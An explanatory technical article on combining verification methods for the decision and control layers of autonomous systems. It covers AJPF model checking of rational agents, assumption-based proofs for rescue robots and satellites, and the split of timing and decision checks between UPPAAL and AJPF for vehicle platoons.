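# Combining verification methods across the decision and control layers of autonomous systems

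## Two layers of an autonomous machine and the ways to verify each

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes its own decisions and acts on them without a person supervising each step. Common examples are driverless cars, uncrewed aircraft, satellites and household robots. Many of these systems have software in two main layers. The decision layer chooses goals, plans and actions in discrete steps, such as changing lane or returning to base. The control layer uses continuous feedback from sensors to make small corrections to motors and other hardware many times a second. An abstraction layer between the two turns measurements into statements such as "safe" and chosen actions into control commands.

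Verification means showing that a system meets its requirements. With two layers, engineers can check each one using a method that suits it. But a result about one layer can't establish whether the car will hit something. For that, engineers have to combine the separate results into a claim about the whole car, called a composed guarantee. This guarantee is only as reliable as the assumptions that connect the layers.

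### From a sensor reading to a motor command

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe a simulated car with adaptive cruise control, an example simple enough to follow in full. The car drives in a single lane behind another car. It tries to reach the speed limit but must keep a safe distance.

The loop starts with numbers: the positions x and speeds v of the follower (f) and the leader (l). The test for a safe distance comes from an earlier proof by Loos and colleagues, and it considers the worst case. Suppose the follower accelerates at its maximum rate A for the whole reaction time ε, and only then brakes, at the weakest rate b that anyone can count on. The leader meanwhile brakes at the hardest possible rate B. During the reaction time the follower covers εv_f + Aε²/2. It then has speed v_f + Aε, and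 needs a further (v_f + Aε)²/2b to stop. The leader needs v_l²/2B. Adding these up, the follower stops behind the leader if

x_f + v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/2B

For example, if both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with A = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared and a reaction time of half a second, the gap must be more than about 55 metres.

This arithmetic stays outside the decision layer, which in the test program receives only four statements. The simulated environment evaluates the inequality and passes the result to the abstraction layer. If the result is yes, the abstraction layer adds the statement "safe" to a store that it shares with the decision layer, and if the result is no, it removes the statement. It produces the second statement by comparing the speed with the limit, and the other two, "driver accelerates" and "driver brakes", from pressure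 on the pedals.

The decision layer here is a rational agent, a decision-making program with explicit beliefs, goals and intentions that people can inspect. Its goal is to drive at the speed limit. If it believes "safe" and the driver is touching neither pedal, it accelerates; otherwise it waits until both conditions hold. When it no longer believes "safe" and the driver is not already braking, it brakes.

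The brakes require a numerical value, which the "brake" command doesn't include, so the command goes back through the abstraction layer. If the driver is pressing a pedal, the abstraction layer uses the driver's value. Otherwise, it issues a plain braking command, and the simulation picks a value at random. The car slows according to the equations of motion, the sensors take new readings, and the loop begins again.

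Software for real roads has a similar structure, with more in each stage. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) describes Autoware, an open-source driving platform, as a pipeline of perception, planning, control and vehicle. The planning stage produces a series of waypoints, each with a position, a heading and a speed. The controller turns these into a steering angle and an acceleration, by default in steps of 0.03 seconds. A fast feedback loop runs between the controller and the vehicle, inside a longer loop that also runs through perception and planning.

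### Why the layers suit different mathematics

Below the abstraction layer the natural language is that of differential equations, which relate quantities to their rates of change. Ishii uses a standard simplified model of a car:

X′ = v cos ψ, Y′ = v sin ψ, ψ′ = (v/L) tan δ, v′ = a

Here X and Y give the position, ψ the heading, v the speed, L the distance between the axles, δ the steering angle and a the acceleration; the prime marks a rate of change. The car's state is four real numbers, so it has infinitely many possible states and nobody can check them one by one. But the motion is smooth, meaning that a small change in steering angle changes the path only slightly, so a mathematician can reason about a whole range of values together.

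Above the abstraction layer, four true-or-false statements have only sixteen combinations, so a computer can try them all. But the car's behaviour no longer changes smoothly with distance. With the values above, the car may accelerate at a gap of 56 metres but must brake at 54 metres. Logic is therefore much more useful than calculus for analysing this kind of program.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2010), in *Satellite Control Using Rational Agent Programming*, contrast control information such as "thruster fuel pressure is 65.3" with decision information such as "a thruster is broken". Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, say this difference makes it feasible to verify decisions. They argue that an agent rarely, if ever, bases a choice on a sensor's exact value. It relies on the control side to alert it when a value crosses a threshold, and the alert is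 typically a yes or a no.

### Safety and liveness

Engineers need a precise statement of what they want before they can verify anything. Temporal logic, the logic of statements whose truth can change over time, helps them write one with the signs □ ("at all future moments") and ◇ ("at some future moment").

A safety property is a claim that something bad never happens, written □¬bad, where ¬ means "not". For the car it might be □¬collision. A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens, written ◇good, for instance ◇at_speed_limit. The signs can also be combined, as in □(request → ◇answer), which means that every request eventually gets an answer.

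Requirements normally need both safety and liveness properties, because a system can be safe without doing its job. A parked car avoids causing collisions but takes nobody anywhere. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, give the example of an automated air traffic controller that keeps the sky free of conflicts by grounding every aircraft. One recorded collision permanently refutes a safety property that forbids collisions, but no finite recording can refute a bare ◇ ("eventually") property, because the required event might still happen. In practice, people often replace "eventually" with a deadline, which turns the claim into a safety property.

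### Six methods of verification

Model checking automatically searches every possible run of a finite model to see whether a property holds. If a run violates the property, the tool returns that run step by step, which is very useful for debugging. If no run does, the property holds for the model. This result applies to the machine only as far as the model represents it accurately, which is why Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues call the method "garbage-in, garbage-out". Large models are also hard to check because the number of combinations grows quickly. Four true-or-false statements have sixteen combinations, and twenty have more than a million.

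Program model checking removes some of the doubt about the model, because it searches runs of the program that will be deployed. Java Pathfinder, for example, executes a Java program on a virtual machine that can return to any point where the run might have gone differently and try the alternative. The user still has to describe the possible external inputs, and the method is slow. When Dennis and colleagues checked one property of a satellite agent that could meet failures in any of three thrusters, the search covered 16,609 states and took an hour and eighteen minutes.

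In theorem proving, the computer checks a proof instead of searching through runs, so the method can cover infinitely many cases. Loos and colleagues proved that their cars would not collide, for any number of cars on a motorway with any number of lanes. However, a skilled person has to guide the proof, and when it gets stuck, the method doesn't automatically produce a counterexample to show whether the property is false or the person needs a better idea.

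Reachability analysis is closer to model checking, but it deals with hybrid systems, whose behaviour mixes discrete switches with continuous motion. A hybrid automaton, a common way to describe such a system, has a set of modes, such as accelerating, braking and holding speed, each with its own differential equations, and rules for switching between them. The tool computes a region that contains every value the variables can reach in one mode, carries the edge of that region over into the next mode, and continues. If the accumulated region never includes a collision, no collision can occur in the model. An algorithm can always determine whether a collision is reachable only for restricted classes of hybrid automata, and the tools slow down badly when there are many discrete states. Dennis and colleagues also object that the starting values in each mode depend on where the previous mode ended,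 which makes it hard to work compositionally by analysing some modes without the rest.

A run-time monitor checks a property while the system is operating. It can work without a model of the road or the weather because it uses data from the actual conditions. However, it covers only the current run, and if the property is "no collision", it reports a violation too late to prevent it. Useful monitors therefore check for earlier warning signs, such as a shrinking gap or a broken assumption.

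Simulation-based testing runs the software in an artificial world. It can exercise all the layers together, including parts that nobody knows how to describe in logic, and it finds many faults. But it samples only a few of a huge number of possible runs, so it cannot show that no faults remain. Developers still rely on it. In the survey *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), testing was the most common method for checking models at 30%, followed by simulation at 24%, while automated model analysis had 10%. Among methods for checking autonomous components during development, automated analysis came last at 3%. The samples were small, with 37 and 34 people.

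Since the methods have different weaknesses, combining them is an obvious idea. *IDDMBSE* (2026), which proposes a design process for autonomous machines, argues for this because the abstractions in model checking quickly lose fidelity, tests cannot guarantee that faults are absent, and monitoring alone cannot constrain the design. Combinations are already common in research. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) report on eleven case studies, most of which use several methods. In one, researchers used static proofs, run-time monitors, simulation and a physical test rig to verify a robot arm for grasping space debris. The physical tests exposed hardware limits affecting requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation. However, running several methods on one machine does not by itself ensure that their results can be combined.

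### Simplifying in a safe direction

Nearly every method above works on a simplified model, and what the result proves depends on whether the model adds or removes behaviours. An over-approximation is a simplified model that allows every behaviour of the real component and possibly more. If the model has no bad behaviours, neither does the component. A bad behaviour in the model may be a false alarm, because the component may not be capable of it.

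Ishii gives an example for a control layer. The full model of the Autoware controller contains sines, cosines and a control law with filters and past values, which makes it difficult to verify in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. Ishii therefore adapted a simpler model, in which the controller may pick any curvature and acceleration that satisfy certain constraints, and proved safety and liveness for that model. Ishii has not proved that the real controller stays within these constraints, but has evidence for it from monitored simulation runs. In those runs the car reached its targets to within roughly 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 metres per second.

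In the logic that Ishii uses, the liveness operator means that at least one run reaches the goal, which is weaker than ◇ holding on every run. Such a claim can hold for the larger model but fail for the real controller, because the successful run may be one that only the model allows. Verifying liveness therefore depends more on the monitored runs than verifying safety does.

Verification of a decision layer usually over-approximates the outside world. Dennis and colleagues let the agent's inputs arrive in any combination, including combinations that could not occur on the road. This cautious choice works well for safety properties. But it also permits a world in which "safe" never becomes true, and there the car never reaches the speed limit. Proving that something good eventually happens (◇good) generally requires an assumption about the surroundings.

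### Contracts, and what it takes to join two of them

A contract states explicitly what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. Farrell and colleagues describe this as a fundamental pattern that many specifications follow.

Dennis and colleagues have a simple example with two rescue robots. One searches rubble for a trapped person and the other lifts the rubble away. Leaving aside that the original formulas concern what each robot believes, model checking each robot separately gives two results:

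- searcher: □(found → ◇sent), so if it finds someone, it eventually sends a message
- lifter: □(received → ◇free), so if it receives such a message, it eventually frees the person

The two robots' separate guarantees do not imply the intended combined guarantee, □(found → ◇free). The searcher guarantees that it sends a message and the lifter assumes that it receives one, but the message has to cross a radio link. The combined guarantee follows if we add the assumption □(sent → ◇received). When the searcher finds a person, it sends a message, the lifter receives it, and the lifter frees the person, with each step happening at the same moment as the previous one or later. An automatic prover confirms this conclusion. Without the added assumption, both robots could work flawlessly and the person could still remain under the rubble. In general, the first component's guarantee must imply the second's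 assumption, if necessary with the help of a further explicit, checkable assumption.

The cruise control has the same structure, with the abstraction layer in place of the radio. Loos and colleagues proved that the cars do not collide if the follower accelerates only when the distance inequality holds and brakes when it does not. Dennis and colleagues proved that their agent accelerates only when it believes "safe". Combining the two proofs requires that the agent believe "safe" only when the inequality holds, which Dennis and colleagues say they assume. This assumption is not trivial. The inequality printed in their paper omits the term εv_f, the distance a moving car covers during the reaction time. This may be only a typo, but with the values used earlier, a program containing it would accept a gap of 35 metres where 55 are necessary, and the proof about the agent would still hold. A second,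 smaller mismatch is that the property they checked rules out accelerating at an unsafe distance, while the collision proof also requires the car to brake. The agent has a rule for braking, but the checked formula does not cover it.

### Where the separation came from

Robot builders layered their software long before anyone tried to verify its parts separately. The book chapter *Autonomous Systems Architectures* describes several approaches. Early symbolic systems sensed, planned and acted in a fixed cycle, which could be too slow. Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture of 1986 stacked simple behaviours and let higher ones override lower ones. It was fast, but it was hard to tell why the robot had done something. Three-layer architectures followed around 1990, with planning at the top and feedback control at the bottom, each running at its own pace. Hybrid automata came instead from the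 mathematical study of switching systems, and by the mid-1990s Alur and colleagues had published algorithms for analysing them.

In 2010, Dennis and colleagues combined a rational agent with an explicit abstraction layer in satellite software. In simulation, when a burst fuel line pushed a satellite out of its orbit, the agent chose a new hardware configuration, requested a fuel-saving path back and handed control to an ordinary feedback controller. They chose this design partly for convenience, because one piece of agent code served every thruster, while many existing tools needed a copy for each. They planned to use formal verification but had not yet done so.

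Three years later Fisher, Dennis and Webster argued for the separation because it helps verification. They proposed using formal verification for the agent, mathematical analysis and simulated testing for the control systems, and real-world testing for the hardware, then connecting the results by reasoning from assumptions to guarantees. Fisher and colleagues later said the benefit was being able to use diverse techniques and integrate them. It is uncertain how many machines have this structure. In Muehlhauser's interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher said that his evidence was anecdotal, but that engineers in aerospace and the car industry gave him the impression of a growing trend. He also wanted to keep the agent as small as possible, because proof does not scale well.

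Researchers combine the results in four main ways. Fisher, Dennis and their collaborators check the decision layer's choices against its own beliefs and leave the outside world to explicit assumptions. Researchers have since extended this approach to the timing of vehicle platoons. Researchers using KeYmaera X and similar tools put decisions and motion in one mathematical model so that one proof covers both. Contract-based methods treat the components separately and focus on the rules for combining what each one assumes and guarantees. Run-time guarding leaves the decision layer unverified and adds a smaller, verified program to block or replace unsafe commands.

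## Verifying what the decision layer believes and chooses

In many autonomous systems, the decision layer replaces a human pilot or operator, while the control layer is of a kind that engineers already trust. The new risk then lies mostly in the decision layer's choices. Dennis and colleagues therefore ask whether the agent would choose as a competent operator would, given the same sensor information. Above all, the agent must never choose an option it believes is unsafe. What happens in the world afterwards is a separate matter, and the theorem should explicitly include any assumptions about the world that the proof depends on.

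### From facts to beliefs

To check a conventional safety property, □¬bad, engineers need a model of the world in which the bad thing could happen, with roads, weather and other drivers. Dennis and colleagues replace this property with □B¬bad, and the liveness property ◇good with ◇B good, where B means "the agent believes". A belief here is a statement that the program has stored or can derive from its store using its rules, so a computer can look it up.

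Neither version implies the other. If a sensor fails, a car may believe it is safe while it is sliding into a ditch, and a false alarm may make it believe that a collision has occurred when none has. The new property, which concerns the car's beliefs, is attractive because someone can prove it without modelling the road.

The team explains the formula □B¬bad as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but that strictly means □¬B bad. An agent with no information about collisions satisfies □¬B bad but not □B¬bad. The team's property language allows B only in front of simple statements that contain no "not", so the tool cannot check □B¬bad directly. Many of the useful properties avoid this problem by requiring a positive belief before an action. The cruise control property was □(A accelerate → B safe), where A marks the agent's latest action, so an agent that knows nothing about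 the distance must not accelerate.

One argument for checking beliefs is that the agent has finitely many choices, whereas their effects in the world are typically infinite. A better argument is that it makes a proof's assumptions easier to see. Any proof that a machine avoids collisions depends on assumptions about the world. In a model of the whole system, these are buried in executable code, where users, and sometimes even the modellers, may not notice them, so the theorem seems more unconditional than it is. If the assumptions are stated at the start of the theorem, a regulator who knows nothing about model checking can still read "messages always arrive" and object. The proof about the agent also still holds when engineers fit a new sensor that supplies the same statements, although they have to re-examine the assumption about the sensor.

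### GWENDOLEN and AJPF

GWENDOLEN is a programming language for rational agents. A program contains beliefs, goals and plans, and each plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. In the rescue example, one of the search robot's plans is roughly that if it wants to leave, doesn't believe a human is in its square, and has another square left to check, it records its current square as empty and moves to the unchecked one. A separate rule lets the robot conclude that the area is empty once it has recorded every square as empty. The robot may leave only when it believes that it has found the human or that the area is empty.

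AJPF (Agent Java Pathfinder) is a program model checker for such agents. The GWENDOLEN interpreter is a Java program, so AJPF can run the interpreter and its agent on Java Pathfinder's backtracking virtual machine. At each state, AJPF can look up what the agent believes (B), has as a goal (G), intends (I) or has just done (A). An agent intends something if it has that thing as a goal and has selected a plan for reaching it.

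Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, used both tools for a simulated driverless taxi on a grid with fixed obstacles. They verified with AJPF that, when the taxi could not avoid a crash, it would choose a direction with low damage if there was one and otherwise a direction with moderate damage. The damage levels are inputs, so the proof covers only how the agent ranks them, not the physics of crashing.

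Researchers still recommend these tools. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that AJPF runs its checks before the robot goes into operation, so they do not slow it down.

### From a list of inputs to a theorem

To verify an agent, Dennis and colleagues first find out what can reach it. In their satellite software, the abstraction layer has one special command for adding a statement to the store it shares with the agent, and another for removing one. By searching the code for these commands, the team could list the possible inputs. There were four kinds:

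- the satellite is close to a certain position
- a certain thruster is broken
- a thruster is using a certain fuel line
- a plan is available for reaching a certain position

For messages between agents, they looked for "send" instructions in the other agents' code. They acknowledge that this leaves out corrupted messages and unknown senders.

Next they replace everything below the agent with a small test environment that draws a new set of inputs at random whenever the agent acts. The model checker, AJPF, branches at each call to the random number generator and explores every possible draw, whereas an ordinary run would test only one sequence of draws. If a property φ passes this check, it holds for any sequence of these inputs.

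To keep the search small, the team treats reasoning as instantaneous, so the inputs change only when the agent acts. The paper states this simplification, but it is less visible than the others because it is in the code of the test environment, so someone who reads only the theorem will miss it.

The last step is deduction. Suppose the world satisfies an assumption ψ, for example that the sensors are accurate. If φ and ψ together imply a further property ξ, the whole system has ξ. Programmers repeat the model checking when they change the agent, but when they learn more about the surroundings, they only have to change ψ and redo the deduction.

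### Finding a person in the rubble

The search robot works on a grid of three by three squares, and its sensor detects a human who is in the same square. Using AJPF, Dennis and colleagues proved the following property for any sequence of sensor reports:

φ: □¬B human → (for every square s, ◇B at(s))

In words, if the robot never believes that it sees a human, then for each of the nine squares it will at some point believe that it is there. The search covered 13 states and took 14 seconds. So far, the proof says nothing about an actual human or about where the robot actually is. Three assumptions make the connection (↔ means "if and only if"):

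- **Correct sensors:** □(B human ↔ the robot and the human are in the same square)
- **Correct movement:** for every square s, □(B at(s) ↔ the robot is in s)
- **Stationary human:** there is a square h such that □(the human is in h)

The claim is that the robot eventually finds the human, meaning it is in the human's square and believes it sees the human.

If the robot ever believes that it sees a human, then by the sensor assumption the two are in the same square at that moment, so the robot has found the human. Now suppose that the robot never believes this.

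1. By φ, the robot at some moment believes that it is in h, since h is one of the nine squares.
2. By the movement assumption, it really is in h at that moment.
3. The human is in h at every moment, and therefore also at this one.
4. The two are in the same square, so by the sensor assumption the robot believes that it sees a human.

This contradicts the supposition that it never does, so the robot must at some point believe that it sees a human. At that point, it has found the human.

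The argument depends on both parts of the sensor assumption. If the sensor gave false alarms, the argument would fail in the case where the robot believes it sees someone, and if the sensor missed people, step 4 would fail.

If the human can move, step 3 fails. The robot still visits all nine squares and still knows where it is, but the human may be somewhere else when the robot reaches h, perhaps in a square the robot has already visited. The proof needs a single square in which the human always is, so assuming that the human is always in some square is not enough. Without that single square, the robot can search the whole grid, conclude that the area is empty and leave a person behind. The team's other result, that the robot leaves only if it believes it has found the human or believes the area is empty, would still be true.

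The movement assumption also has a flaw. In the program, the robot records its new position before it gives the command to move, so it briefly believes it is in a square it has not reached. Dennis and colleagues warn that this would be dangerous in practice. Strictly speaking, it also makes the assumption false, but the proof is easy to repair. It is enough to assume that whenever the robot believes it is in a square, it eventually gets there, because a stationary human will still be in h when the robot arrives. Such a problem is much easier to notice and fix when the assumption is written explicitly in the theorem.

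Dennis and colleagues also confirmed the original theorem with an automatic prover, the Logics Workbench. They entered each belief as a symbol with no internal structure, so the deduction needed ordinary temporal logic but no special logic of belief.

Deduction can also save computing time. For the searcher and the lifter linked by radio, checking the searcher's part covered 52 states in 18 seconds, and checking the lifter's part covered 28 states in 7 seconds. A short deduction from these two results gives the same conclusion as checking both robots together, which covered 254 states in 78 seconds under the assumption that messages arrive.

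The lifter also shows why it is useful to verify intentions. In one version of the program, it keeps removing rubble until its sensors report that the area is clear. The program can't ensure that they ever will, so nobody can prove from the program alone that the lifter will eventually believe the human is free. The team could prove the weaker property that once the lifter believes it knows where the human is, it eventually either intends to free the human or believes the human is free. This property concerns what the lifter tries to do, which is about as much as anyone can prove about a decision layer without making assumptions about its environment.

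### Satellites and the cases that testing missed

The team wrote the rescue code to illustrate the method. The satellite code is better evidence because they developed it for another project, without verification in mind, and had already tested it. A satellite in low orbit is visible from a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so it helps if the satellite can handle faults on its own. Each satellite in the study had to take up a position in a formation. It had thrusters along three axes, each with two fuel lines, and the agent could switch to the other line if one burst.

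The three main results below for a single satellite assume that the agent receives a plan when it asks for one, and that when it carries out a plan, it eventually believes it has reached the position.

| Thrusters that may fail | What the team proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The agent eventually believes that it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| x, y and z | The agent eventually believes that it is holding its position, or it believes that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
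| x only | The agent eventually believes that it is holding its position, if switching fuel lines works and the fault never leads to an abort | 2,754 | 9 min 4 s |

The 10 seconds come from the preprint by Dennis and colleagues; the journal version has 12.

Thruster failures may not account for all of the 500-fold increase in states, because these runs checked different properties. Each state count is for the program combined with an automaton that tracks the property, so changing the property can change the count even if the program and its inputs stay the same. The longest run also proved less than the shortest one, because a satellite that notices a broken thruster and gives up would satisfy the property it checked. Only the run with a single faulty thruster shows that the agent recovers. When the team tried to add the conditions for the other two thrusters, the automaton became too large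 to build in a reasonable time.

Before model checking, the team had tested the software in simulation, with a "gremlin" program that caused hardware failures at specified points. They had also run it on physical test satellites, which they pushed off course by hand. Model checking still found cases that the agent's plans did not cover. In one, the agent had already aborted its manoeuvre when it received a report of a newly broken thruster. In another, the agent had repaired a thruster and then received a report that it was broken again. The programmers added plans for these cases, and in the final code the agent aborts if a fault returns after a repair.

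Both cases depend on reports arriving in an awkward order while the situation changes quickly. A person picking failure points by hand can easily miss such an order, whereas AJPF tries every report on its list after every action. This is only one program, but it suggests the method is worth using to find faults even when nobody needs the final proof.

### A guarantee about decisions, not outcomes

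One objection is that a satellite's owner wants to know whether it will hold its position, which a proof about the agent's beliefs does not establish. In the extreme case, an agent with disconnected sensors never believes that anything bad is happening, so it satisfies □¬B bad even when something bad is happening.

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) provide a less artificial example in *Safe-ROS*. They wrote a GWENDOLEN agent to stop a nuclear inspection robot when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres, and used AJPF to verify □(B too_close → ◇B stopped). However, the agent's only plan sends the stop command and then adds the belief "stopped" without waiting for a measurement, so the property would hold even if the wheels kept turning. The property may also hold trivially, because the test environment printed in the paper supplies "stopped" at random but never supplies "too_close". If the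 complete version does the same, the agent never had to react. AJPF also cannot express explicit deadlines, so a requirement to stop immediately became a requirement to stop eventually.

The team covered part of the gap with a proof and laboratory tests. They proved that a model of the software between the agent and the wheels replaces every velocity command with zero after a stop request, and the robot stopped every time in the tests. They left a guarantee for the whole system to future work.

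Dennis and colleagues accept that their guarantees cover the system's decisions and not its external effects. They reply that nobody can guarantee effects without assumptions about the world, and that with such assumptions one can infer outcomes from the agent's beliefs, as in the rescue proof. For the satellite, this inference would require evidence that the control layer carries out its plans and that the agent is in the middle of the formation when it believes it is.

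This reply is right, but its value depends on how much it assumes. The assumption "messages arrive" is modest and fairly easy to test. The assumption "whenever the satellite carries out a plan, it eventually believes that it is in position" covers most of the control layer's job, including navigation and the physics of flight. The team thinks it unlikely that anyone could ever guarantee this and would prefer theorems with probabilities. Such a theorem might show, for example, that if sensors and actions were each reliable 98% of the time, the agent would avoid believing it is in a bad state 97% of the time. At the time this was planned as future work, and Fisher told Muehlhauser that they could verify agents or probabilities but not yet both. According to Benjumea and colleagues, AJPF still did not support probabilities in 2025.

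A verification result about an agent's decisions is still useful when its assumptions are doubtful. If a car provably never accelerates unless it believes "safe", and it accelerates into the car in front, investigators can check the sensors and the abstraction layer before the agent's rules. This helps only if the required belief comes from outside the agent, because investigators learn very little from a belief the agent gives itself, such as "stopped".

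### The number of inputs

The other main objection is the amount of computation, because n independent yes-or-no inputs give 2ⁿ combinations to try after each action. The satellite run without failures had two such inputs and four combinations. The run with three faulty thrusters had eight inputs and 256 combinations, and it covered only one position in the formation. The software allows eight positions and two fuel lines per thruster. Treating all of these as independent inputs would give 25 inputs and more than 33 million combinations. The team therefore selected the inputs for each run by hand and listed them beside the results, so the claim that every combination was tried applies only to the listed inputs.

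AJPF is also slow to produce each state, because it executes the real program along with its interpreter. When Dennis and colleagues enlarged the rescue grid from 9 squares to 36, the number of states for one property rose from 52 to 187, but verification time rose from 31 seconds to 14 minutes. They attribute the slowdown to how GWENDOLEN evaluates rules, and call the slowness of agent verification their most urgent problem.

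One response is to give the agent less to do. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Fisher explained that separate, lower-level modules do the planning, and the agent only chooses between their plans. He hoped that 1,000 symbolic rules, or even 100, could do what might otherwise take a network of 100,000 nodes. Another response is to exclude inputs that cannot occur together, such as a driver braking and accelerating at once. But a faulty sensor might report that combination, so the exclusion is another assumption to state and defend.

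Faster tools would help too. Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, cite an earlier comparison in which SPIN, a widely used model checker, took 65 seconds to check a property that took AJPF nine hours. But SPIN works on a translation of the agent program, so someone has to show that the translation is faithful. Yang and Holvoet automatically translate programs in the agent language vGOAL for two fast model checkers, and prove that the translated model behaves the same way as the original.

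They tried it on three warehouse robots. As they increased each robot's list of goals from one to three, the number of states grew from 1,799 to 45,743. Checking had become much faster, and generating the model now took most of the time. For the largest case, generation took almost seven hours, and the model checker NuSMV then needed about 24 minutes.

Tools from 2025 and 2026 handle larger problems, but mostly of other kinds. *ATL*AS* (2025) describes a symbolic model checker, which works with formulas that stand for whole sets of states. It handled more than 3 million states in under an hour and a half, but its input is a model of several interacting agents, not an agent's program. *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies symbolic checking to a related style of program, but the time still rose steeply with the number of events. *Agentproof*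 (2026) checks the workflows of AI agents in under a second, even with 5,000 nodes. It looks for faults such as dead ends and broken ordering rules, and does not consider the agents' beliefs.

AI has made a large difference to the verification of ordinary software. *FM-Agent* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to reason about code function by function. It worked through a set of large systems in about two days, which no existing verification tool could do. But the method is not sound. It can miss faults, so a clean result is not a proof. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) keeps a conventional model checker and uses AI to direct it. The checker analyzes one function at a time, with contracts replacing some of the functions which that function calls. An agent program might be divided similarly, plan by plan, but this work deals with ordinary code that has no explicit beliefs or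 goals.

None of this yet helps much in verifying a GWENDOLEN program with many inputs. The practical answer is still to keep the agent small, and the agent that Benjumea and colleagues verified in 2025 has a single plan.

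## Splitting decisions and timing between two model checkers: vehicle platoons

Timing matters on a motorway, but a proof that an agent eventually acts does not show whether it acts within ten seconds or ten hours. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) checked the decisions of vehicles in a platoon with the model checker AJPF and their timing with a second model checker, UPPAAL. They also proved a theorem about what the two sets of results establish together.

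A platoon is a line of vehicles driving close behind one another. A professional driver controls the first vehicle, the leader, and the others follow it automatically. An agent in the leader coordinates the platoon by radio. Each follower has its own agent, written in GWENDOLEN, that runs above ordinary feedback controllers for speed and steering.

### Joining a platoon

Suppose a car wants to join in front of a truck that is already in the platoon.

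1. The car's agent sends the leader a request with the position it wants.
2. If the platoon is below its maximum length, the leader tells the truck to increase its gap from about 5 metres to about 17.
3. When the truck reports that the gap is open, the leader sends the car an agreement.
4. The car's driver changes lane by hand.
5. The car's agent switches on automatic speed control, and the car approaches the vehicle ahead.
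6. When the distance is less than 20 metres, the agent switches on automatic steering and reports to the leader.
7. The leader tells the truck to close up again, and then confirms to the car that it has joined.

To leave the platoon, a vehicle asks the leader for permission and widens its gap. It then returns control of speed and steering to the driver, who changes lanes.

Many of the requirements concern the order of these steps. For example, a vehicle may start changing lane only after the leader agrees. The leader also can't keep a gap open indefinitely, so if the car doesn't report success in time, the leader orders the truck to close up.

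*Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), the journal version, explains why the leader handles one request at a time. Suppose one vehicle is widening its gap in order to leave, while the vehicle behind it is making room for a car to join. If the first vehicle leaves before the car arrives, the platoon has a very large hole, and closing it could cause a crash with the joining car.

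### Why neither checker was enough

AJPF has no clock, and the team considered it too slow to check a whole platoon.

UPPAAL works on timed automata, which have a finite set of locations, arrows between them, and clocks that all advance at the same rate. An arrow can have a condition, such as "only if the clock shows at least 5", and can reset a clock. A location can have a time limit by which the automaton must leave it. A timed automaton can therefore describe a vehicle that takes between 5 and 15 seconds to widen its gap. UPPAAL can check statements such as ◇≤5 finish, "it finishes within 5 seconds", but it has no operators for belief.

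In principle, a single logic could include clocks, beliefs and intentions. The team outlined one but decided against building a checker for it. They wanted to verify the program that would control the vehicles, rather than a model of it, for certification. They had no detailed code for the radio protocol, the controllers or the road, so they needed models of those anyway.

### The theorem

The theorem is about a system of two vehicles, and the team says that it generalises easily to more:

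S = V₁ ∥ A₁ ∥ C ∥ A₂ ∥ V₂

Here A₁ and A₂ are the agent programs. V₁ and V₂ are timed automata that model everything below and around each agent, including the control layer and the road. C is a timed automaton for the radio link, and ∥ means the parts run in parallel.

A prime marks a simplified version. V′ and C′ have no clocks, so a reply that takes 5 to 15 seconds in V can take any length of time in V′. A′ has no beliefs or intentions, only the order in which the agent receives and sends messages and commands. The requirements consist of φ_a, about what the agents believe and do, and φ_t, about time. The sign ⊨ means "satisfies". The theorem is that if

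- (a) V₁′ ∥ A₁ ∥ C′ ⊨ φ_a
- (b) V₂′ ∥ A₂ ∥ C′ ⊨ φ_a
- (c) V₁ ∥ A₁′ ∥ C ∥ A₂′ ∥ V₂ ⊨ φ_t

then S ⊨ φ_a ∧ φ_t.

AJPF checks each agent program separately, in an environment without clocks, and UPPAAL checks the whole platoon with clocks but with simplified agents. If both checks succeed, the whole system S has both kinds of property. However, S contains the actual agent programs but only models of the vehicles, the road and the radio link. The team leaves the control systems to control engineers.

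### The proof, line by line

The first step of the proof restores the clocks. Removing a time limit only allows more behaviour, so V₁′ and C′ over-approximate V₁ and C. Therefore, if φ_a holds on every run with V₁′ and C′, it also holds on every run with V₁ and C. The same argument works for the second vehicle.

This step needs a condition that is missing from the proof. Kim, Jamroga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems*, proved a similar result for timed models, but only for runs that never get stuck and in which time keeps advancing. Suppose that V₁ contains a clock condition that can never come true, so the agent waits forever for a reply. V₁′ has no clock condition, so the reply arrives. AJPF could then confirm that the agent eventually switches on automatic steering, although in the timed system it never does. This problem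 can affect the liveness properties that the platoon team verified. Safety properties don't have it, because whatever the timed system does before it gets stuck can also happen without clocks.

Next, the proof combines the two vehicles. Each property in φ_a concerns only one agent's beliefs and actions, so a result about the first agent still holds when the second is present. This requires C′ to allow every message the second agent might send, because C′ stood in for that agent when AJPF checked the first.

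By (c), the platoon with simplified agents satisfies the timing property φ_t. The agent programs contain no time constraints, so the team concludes that A₁ has the same timed behaviour as A₁′, and A₂ the same as A₂′. Replacing the simplified agents with the real ones therefore leaves φ_t true. Together with φ_a, this gives the theorem.

This conclusion depends on the absence of time constraints and also on A₁′ allowing every order of messages and commands that A₁ can produce. If someone accidentally left the join request out of the simplified agents, UPPAAL would still confirm that every completed join takes the right amount of time, because no vehicle would ever join.

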